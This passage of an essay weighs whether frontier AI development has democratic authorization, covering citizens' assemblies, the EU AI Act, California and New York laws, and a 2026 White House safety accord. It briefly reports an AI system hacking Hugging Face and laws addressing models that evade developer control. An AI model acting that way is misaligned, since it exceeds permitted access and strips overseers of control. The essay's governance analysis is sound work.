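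Public acceptance was necessary in practice because the database would be less useful if many people opted out, and patients who feared exposure might stop telling their doctors the truth. But acceptance could not have replaced the statute, because doctors owe each patient a duty of confidentiality. Without the statute, a doctor could not have shared the records of a patient who had said nothing, even if most people in the town were happy to share theirs.

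The statute was also a fairly weak authorization. Parliament had passed a very long Act that reorganized the whole health service and did not mention care.data. A member could have supported it without thinking about this database. The program's collapse is therefore better evidence against relying on a vague law than against relying on a specific vote. In 2014, Parliament voted on the more specific question of how officials could share such data, and it restricted sharing to purposes connected with health and care.

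An AI developer depends much less on the public's cooperation. Public distrust may not slow a company down at all if it already has enough data, computers and money.

### Should experts decide?

Care.data's organizers could have argued that the public did not understand the program. The political scientist Robert Dahl considered a version of this argument with much higher stakes in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He observed that Americans elected their presidents and Congress, but a small group of officials and specialists had made most of the important decisions about nuclear weapons. He saw this as a drift from democracy toward what he called guardianship, rule by people who are supposed to know best. The idea goes back to Plato, who wanted philosophers to govern.

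Dahl took the case for guardianship seriously. We don't let passengers vote on how to land a plane, and nuclear strategy is at least as hard as flying. If a mistake could kill millions, it seems reckless to leave the decision to people who have never studied the subject.

His main reply is that such decisions also require moral judgment, which technical training doesn't supply. A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill but has no special knowledge of whether it is right to threaten those people to deter a war. Estimating a risk is also different from deciding whether to take it. Two engineers may agree that a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance per year of a serious accident but disagree about whether the electricity is worth that risk. Specialists also tend to know a lot about one part of a problem and little about the rest.

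Dahl also doubted that guardians would remain good once they had power that nobody could take away. He accepted the use of experts. Citizens can delegate a decision to people who know more without giving up control, as long as they can check the results and take the power back.

The argument for guardianship is weaker still when the guardians run AI companies. Plato wanted his rulers to study for decades and own no private property. Investors and boards choose AI executives, who may become very rich if the technology succeeds. Many executives know more about AI than legislators do, which is a good reason for a legislature to question them, but that knowledge gives them no special insight into how much danger a Kenyan farmer should accept.

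### What elected bodies get wrong

Elected legislatures can still make bad decisions. In October 2002, Congress voted explicitly to authorize war against Iraq, by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. It relied on the administration's claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, which turned out to be false. Few members had read the full classified assessment, which included dissenting views. A legislature voting on frontier AI could also rely on bad information, since developers hold much of the evidence.

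Industries can also capture the bodies meant to control them. An industry that expects to make billions has a strong incentive to hire lobbyists and fund campaigns, while each citizen has only a small interest in any one vote. The Finnish opposition made a mild version of this charge about the new nuclear law. The public can see how members vote and punish them for it at the next election, but this offers limited protection if most voters are thinking about other issues.

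The most serious objection is that an elected government can be reckless with people who have no vote. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, which it administered for most of that time on behalf of the United Nations. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, and radioactive ash fell on the people of Rongelap Atoll. The islanders petitioned the United Nations the following month to stop the tests, but the United States continued them for another four years. An elected Congress had funded the tests, but it was not accountable to the people of Rongelap.

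In each of these cases, a decision had democratic authorization and was still wrong or badly made, so authorization is not enough by itself to make a dangerous activity rightful. But none of the objections favors informal acceptance. Customers are easier to misinform than legislators, who can at least summon witnesses. Relying on informal acceptance doesn't solve the problem of regulatory capture, because it leaves companies with no regulator at all. And neither sales to Americans nor an act of Congress can show that the Marshall Islanders consented.

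The objections suggest that a good authorization would need more than a vote. Someone independent should provide the evidence, as STUK does in Finland. The people most endangered by the activity should also have some power of their own, like the host municipality's veto. But an extinction-level risk endangers everyone equally, so there is no host municipality to hold a veto.

### Proposals for AI

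The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Under the statement, the prohibition would remain until there is both broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in." The statement is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition or decide whether its conditions had been met.

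In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), the political theorist Hélène Landemore, with Sorota and Tang, argued for involving randomly chosen citizens in decisions about AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

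Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries race because each fears that the others won't slow down. They compare this to the "stag hunt" from game theory, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter would prefer the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 4 if both develop AI slowly and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will go slowly with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from going slowly and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing, so it should go slowly if *p* is more than two-thirds. The practical task is then to make each country confident enough that the other will go slowly. Landemore and Tang think this requires inspection and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom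 the companies hire, and who apply the companies' own risk limits, would not reassure a rival government.

The argument depends on how much each country thinks a lead is worth. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would always do better by racing, however trustworthy its rival. No assembly could then solve the problem by building trust, and the countries would need some way to punish whoever broke the agreement.

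A global assembly would represent the world better than any existing legislature. If 1,000 members were drawn at random from the world's population, about 40 would be Americans. Finland would get 0.7 of a member on average, so there would be about an even chance of having no Finns.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) describes how a global process could begin quickly. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI. People would then discuss the resulting draft with one another online to test and improve it. National assemblies and, where possible, referendums would follow, and then a global assembly. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the final document would not be enforceable in court, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint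 research or computer chips.

Landemore admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy because the participants might not be representative. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations built on those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. This is a reasonable defense of starting with an imperfect process, but it is less reassuring when the decision is whether to risk extinction, which might leave no later generations to make corrections. The companies would also be running a consultation about themselves. Landemore wants governments and the United Nations to give the later stages official standing.

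National citizens' assemblies show how much it matters whether citizens' recommendations lead to a binding decision. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 voters approved the change in a referendum by about two to one. In France, President Macron promised to pass on 150 citizens' climate proposals "without filter," but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. Both assemblies studied their subjects carefully, but only the Irish one led to a binding public vote on its central proposal.

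*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller and more enforceable process. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. It would choose three AI constitutions, similar to Claude's, from drafts by AI companies, researchers, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A federal center for AI standards would check the drafts and test models trained on them. Companies would have to adopt one of the three if they wanted federal contracts.

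Frazier doesn't want Congress to do this, because so many Americans distrust it that they would reject whatever it chose. He also points to Facebook's failed experiment with letting users vote on its policies. In 2012 about 670,000 people voted on changes that included abolishing these votes, and 88 percent opposed the changes. Facebook went ahead, in effect treating the other users' silence as permission, because it had promised to follow the result only if 30 percent of its roughly one billion users voted.

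A randomly chosen council avoids the problem of low turnout, but 100 people are a small sample. If they had voted on Zwentendorf with the same opinions as the Austrian public, either side would have been almost equally likely to win. The sample size matters less if members change their minds as they learn, which is the point of the training. A bigger limitation is that Frazier's council would decide how AI models behave, but not whether anyone should build them. A company could also keep its own constitution by giving up federal work.

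A treaty could prohibit the activity itself. In 1963, partly because of public alarm about fallout, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. A treaty on AI could similarly limit the size of training runs and provide for inspections, and Amodei's idea of joint oversight by democratic governments would probably need a treaty too. But a treaty binds only the countries that join, and most treaties allow them to leave. It can also be less democratic than it looks. An agreement between the United States and China would cover the two leading AI powers, but only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out.

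| Proposal | Who decides | Does the decision bind? | Whom it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Only if governments turn it into law | An unspecified "public" |
| Global citizens' assembly | Ordinary people from around the world | Not in law; it relies on trust and reputation | Humanity, apart from future generations |
| People's AI Constitution Council | 100 randomly chosen Americans | Only companies that want federal contracts | Americans |
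| Treaty | Governments, often with their legislatures' approval | Countries that join, until they leave | Those countries' citizens, if their governments are accountable |

The proposals that represent the most people have the least power to enforce a decision, but proposals could be combined. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. A treaty could require governments to consult a global assembly before relaxing its limits. This would give the assembly a role in a binding procedure, and governments would have to explain themselves to people outside their own countries.

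### What would count as buy-in?

"Buy-in" usually means that people support a plan, whether or not anyone has asked them to approve it. An office manager may want her staff's buy-in for a new computer system she has already ordered. On this reading, the Statement on Superintelligence asks for acceptance, which a survey could measure. A poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement found that about 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. If another poll in 2030 found 64 percent in favor of building it, the institute's condition might be met without a vote.

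The statement doesn't specify how much support is "strong," or whether people in India and Nigeria count. Companies could run advertising campaigns before the survey, and might even offer their user numbers as proof of buy-in.

The condition could also mean that the public must authorize the plan through a referendum or an elected legislature. This reading fits the statement's purpose better, since its supporters presumably don't want a chatbot's popularity to end the prohibition.

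But the prohibition would have to be a law or a treaty, so some official body would have to lift it. If that body were an elected legislature, allowing superintelligence would require both its vote, which would supply the democratic authorization, and public support, much as a mining company needs both a permit and a social license. If an unelected government could lift the prohibition, a survey would be a poor substitute for a vote.

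Drafters of the prohibition could avoid the ambiguity by specifying which body may lift it, what majority is required, and which countries' people must agree. Kreisky's government specified the first two for Zwentendorf, and it had to accept a result it didn't want.

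## What permission do frontier AI developers have today?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires companies to get permission before training a frontier model. Companies may train these models because no law forbids it, though several laws regulate how they do it. In June 2026, the American government temporarily took two finished models off the market.

China does require something like permission. A company there must pass a security assessment and register its model with the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public. But the regulator is mostly concerned with the content of chatbots' output, and it answers to a government that citizens can't remove.

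### What the European Union requires

The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

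The Commission can therefore stop a company from selling a model in Europe, which users and protesters cannot do. But a developer only has to tell the Commission about a new model and doesn't have to wait for an answer. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, though lawyers disagree about how much this covers. A company that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers may have fewer obligations to the Commission than one that sells it.

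Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, although Meta refused. The code includes loss of human control among the risks companies must consider. Each company proposes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

One could argue that the Act authorizes frontier AI by implication, because legislators banned some uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but chose to regulate general-purpose models. This argument is much stronger than one based on chatbot sales, because an elected parliament considered the technology and attached conditions to it. The Act probably does show that Europe's representatives were willing to let companies sell models like those of 2024. It is much weaker evidence that they decided to accept some chance of extinction. The Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models,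 and the rules that negotiators added set no maximum level of risk for legislators to vote on.

### Two weakened state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The Act covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, including some in which a model evades its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

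The Act doesn't limit how much risk a company may take. If a company published a framework allowing a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and then followed it, many people would be alarmed, but the company probably wouldn't have violated the Act.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

Legislators in both states had voted for something stronger. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it. The governors were elected too, and they were using their constitutional powers. But two legislatures had voted to forbid unreasonable risks, so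 it would be strange to interpret the lack of a ban as public permission to take them.

### The federal government

In July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill the proposal, criticized by Amodei, to block state AI laws. This is the Senate's clearest vote on AI regulation, but it decided only that states could keep making rules. The margin is also a little misleading, because Ted Cruz, the senator who had led the effort to block the state laws, voted with the majority once he was going to lose.

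Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety since then. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them. A Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by September lawmakers were showing more willingness to regulate AI, but he warned that they might not act quickly.

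Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could lead to a federal standard, although differing state laws will remain. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

Ordinary law applies to AI developers in the meantime. OpenAI faces a class action over its AI's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the plaintiffs argue the AI's autonomy is no defense. If they win, other developers will have a stronger reason to contain their models, but such a suit can begin only after someone has suffered harm.

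Federal officials have also intervened without a new law. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department center evaluate early versions of their models before release (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). The next month the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), the controls effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to improve security.

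The export controls are probably the nearest thing to a federal licensing decision on frontier AI so far. An identifiable authority said no, the company made changes, and the authority then let it go ahead. But officials were using a power that Congress had created for a different purpose, to control who abroad can get sensitive technology. They also applied it to finished models, so it would do little about a danger that arose during training.

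In August, the White House and several AI companies went over a voluntary framework for evaluating models, which the White House declined to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Voters can't hold anyone responsible for approving a model under standards they have never seen, though there may be good security reasons for keeping some tests secret.

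### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories included Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Despite its title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not permission to build something that outperforms people at everything.

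Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

- Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
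- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board should oversee all of this and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. These are sensible precautions, though some companies were already taking some of them. The accord doesn't specify what an auditor should do after finding that a model might kill everyone, or how high a chance of that is unacceptable.

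Nobody can enforce the accord directly. Trump called it "morally binding," and the companies announced no penalty for breaking it. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

There may be indirect ways to enforce the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when companies broke privacy promises. It might treat false claims about safety audits the same way. However, Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. California could also fine a developer for ignoring the accord's four layers if the developer had copied them into the framework it has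 to publish there.

Commentators on the accord disagree mostly about how much to expect from self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation needs the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Wheeler's objection matters most for authorization, because a company that decides what its auditors may examine has not submitted to anyone else's judgment.

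### Is a president's endorsement authorization?

Trump said the accord was "almost like a constitution, in a way," and that he had "signed it as president" (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*).

A defender of AI developers could fairly argue that President Trump has given them some democratic permission. He won the 2024 election on a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. He revoked it on his first day back in office. Voters could have known that he favored lighter regulation, and he has since publicly endorsed the work of six named companies. An accountable official made these decisions, which distinguishes them from the silence of people who have never thought about the subject.

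An executive can also give democratic authorization. Finland's ministers will do so for nuclear plants from 2027, but under a power that parliament gave them and after STUK has assessed the plant's safety. No American statute gives the president the power to approve frontier models or sets out what he must consider before doing so. Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case suggests that a president's authority is uncertain when he acts without Congress, even if he is only seizing a mill. Approving a risk to everyone's life on their behalf would seem to need a mandate at least as clear as seizing a mill does.

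It also seems that refusal was not possible. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day Trump signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the companies' terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Finland's parliament, by contrast, had rejected a reactor before it approved one.

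The clearest reason to doubt that the accord is a permit is that the six companies never needed it to train their models. If the next president withdrew the government's signature, they could continue as before, whereas a nuclear plant that lost its license would have to shut down.

Trump's endorsement is therefore evidence that an elected leader wants AI development to go ahead, and it could help persuade Congress to authorize it. Voters outside the United States can't hold him responsible for the endorsement, and Americans can't vote him out over it because he can't run again.

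### What developers say gives them standing

OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary must act in another's interest, as a trustee does with a child's inheritance. A child's trustee usually answers to a court that can remove him, but humanity has no similar way to dismiss OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, a trust that is supposed to consider the public benefit can choose most of the board. Its trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no vote there either.

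Amodei doesn't claim that Anthropic's structure is enough. In September 2026 he said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and that month he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "society must have a say in how this technology is used." Lovely recounts that when a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give up the technology to the government, Amodei said he would, "to the right combination of governments." He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a company, so he suggested oversight or joint governance by several democracies, though he wasn't sure about "handing over" the technology.

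He goes further than most executives by conceding that somebody else should have authority over Anthropic's work. His worry about a single government is also reasonable. But the arrangement he describes does not exist, and until it does, his company makes the decisions. He also seems to assume that the alternative to private control is handing the technology to a government. Finland's parliament did not take over TVO when it decided whether the company could build its reactor. Congress could similarly vote on whether Anthropic may train a more dangerous model and, if it approved, leave the company to run its own business.

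In October 2026, Altman spoke of accepting some bad outcomes from AI. The general principle is hard to dispute, since a society that refused every bad outcome would have no cars or hospitals. But whether a developer's tolerance is justified depends largely on which outcomes it covers and who agreed to accept them. A developer who accepts extinction as a possible outcome also accepts it on behalf of other people, including those who have never used a chatbot.

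Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a more modest claim at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He warned that the industry would lose its "social permission" to use scarce energy if AI did not improve areas such as health and education. Cooney talked about mining in similar terms in 1997. Nadella was talking about electricity, which people can see on their bills. His argument is a good reason for Microsoft to make AI useful, but a further argument is needed to show that useful products also earn permission for a risk of extinction.

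### How to build it, or whether to build it

Lovely thinks Amodei's talk of society having a say avoids the main question. He publicly asked Amodei whether any country's people would choose to build a technology that replaces their labor. He also asked whether any citizens' assembly or Brexit-scale referendum would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable versions of themselves. The philosopher Émile Torres, a longtime critic of the AI industry, likewise objects that people get to discuss how to shape AI but never whether companies should build it.

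Current laws mostly support this. Developers in California have to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, and developers in Europe have to reduce it, but nobody has asked voters in either place whether the work should continue. The accord also assumes that the work will continue.

The objection needs some qualification, because a legislature can take up the question whenever it likes. AI companies can't forbid Congress to vote on a moratorium, but they can influence who sits in Congress. Brockman is a major donor to a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state regulation of AI, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports safety rules. Both are taking part in the democratic process legally, but the public doesn't set the agenda on equal terms with them.

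Developers usually answer that if one company stopped, others would build the technology anyway, and might be less careful. Anthropic has long described its existence as a bet based on this reasoning. Duball reports that Amodei, after signing the accord, said companies had to work together to "win safely." Trump applied the same reasoning to China, telling reporters that the race had no "second place."

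The argument has some force, but it depends on how a careful company's entry changes the race. Suppose a careless company working alone would create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a careful one 5 percent. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 7.5 percent. But each company may cut corners to beat the other. If competition adds 3 percentage points to both risks, the overall risk becomes 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 13 = 10.5 percent, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company that wants to build AI is likely to make favorable guesses.

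A single company can also slow down without stopping entirely. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model." Rugaber and colleagues report no sign that OpenAI fell behind as a result, though a company can delay for weeks much more easily than it can stop for years.

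Even if a developer is right that its competitors would continue without it, this shows only that continuing is better than dropping out. Every competitor, including a careless one, can make the same argument. If they all believe it, they have a strong reason to ask for a law that binds them all.

### Does the public accept frontier AI?

The permissive thesis depends on informal acceptance existing. More than a billion people use AI, which is good evidence that they find it useful. But in a poll that AP-NORC published on October 8, 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast. Only 8 percent said too slowly, so at most 28 percent could have thought the pace about right. The poll is evidence that Americans are unhappy with how quickly companies are moving, but it doesn't show that they want development to stop or what people in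 other countries think, and it didn't ask about extinction. The number of users is even weaker evidence of what people think about the pace, because using a chatbot doesn't give them a choice about how fast AI is developed.

Protest is also becoming more common. Besides the votes against data centers in November, Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. A new campaign may have few supporters, so its launch is little evidence of what the majority thinks. But anyone who took the lack of protest as evidence of consent now has to account for these objections.

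The government and the companies seem to know people are worried. Rugaber and colleagues write that the White House meeting in September was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Altman said the same day that OpenAI needed to make confident claims about safety so that people would not have "a bunch of anxiety." If executives believed the public had already accepted their work, they would have had less need to reassure people.

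Some evidence points the other way. Smith observes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, so many people who dislike its pace evidently had other priorities. This may count as toleration in a descriptive sense. People in other countries may also be more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are. But most Americans seem to tolerate AI as a set of useful products, with a good deal of worry, and they have had few chances to accept or refuse the larger project separately.

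Acceptance may still grow. Trump predicted that data centers would become "very popular" after companies agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs. He may be right, since people can come to accept a local nuisance if they are compensated enough. But a town that welcomes a data center on those terms will have agreed to have a large building nearby in return for better schools or cheaper energy, not to bear a risk of catastrophe from AI.
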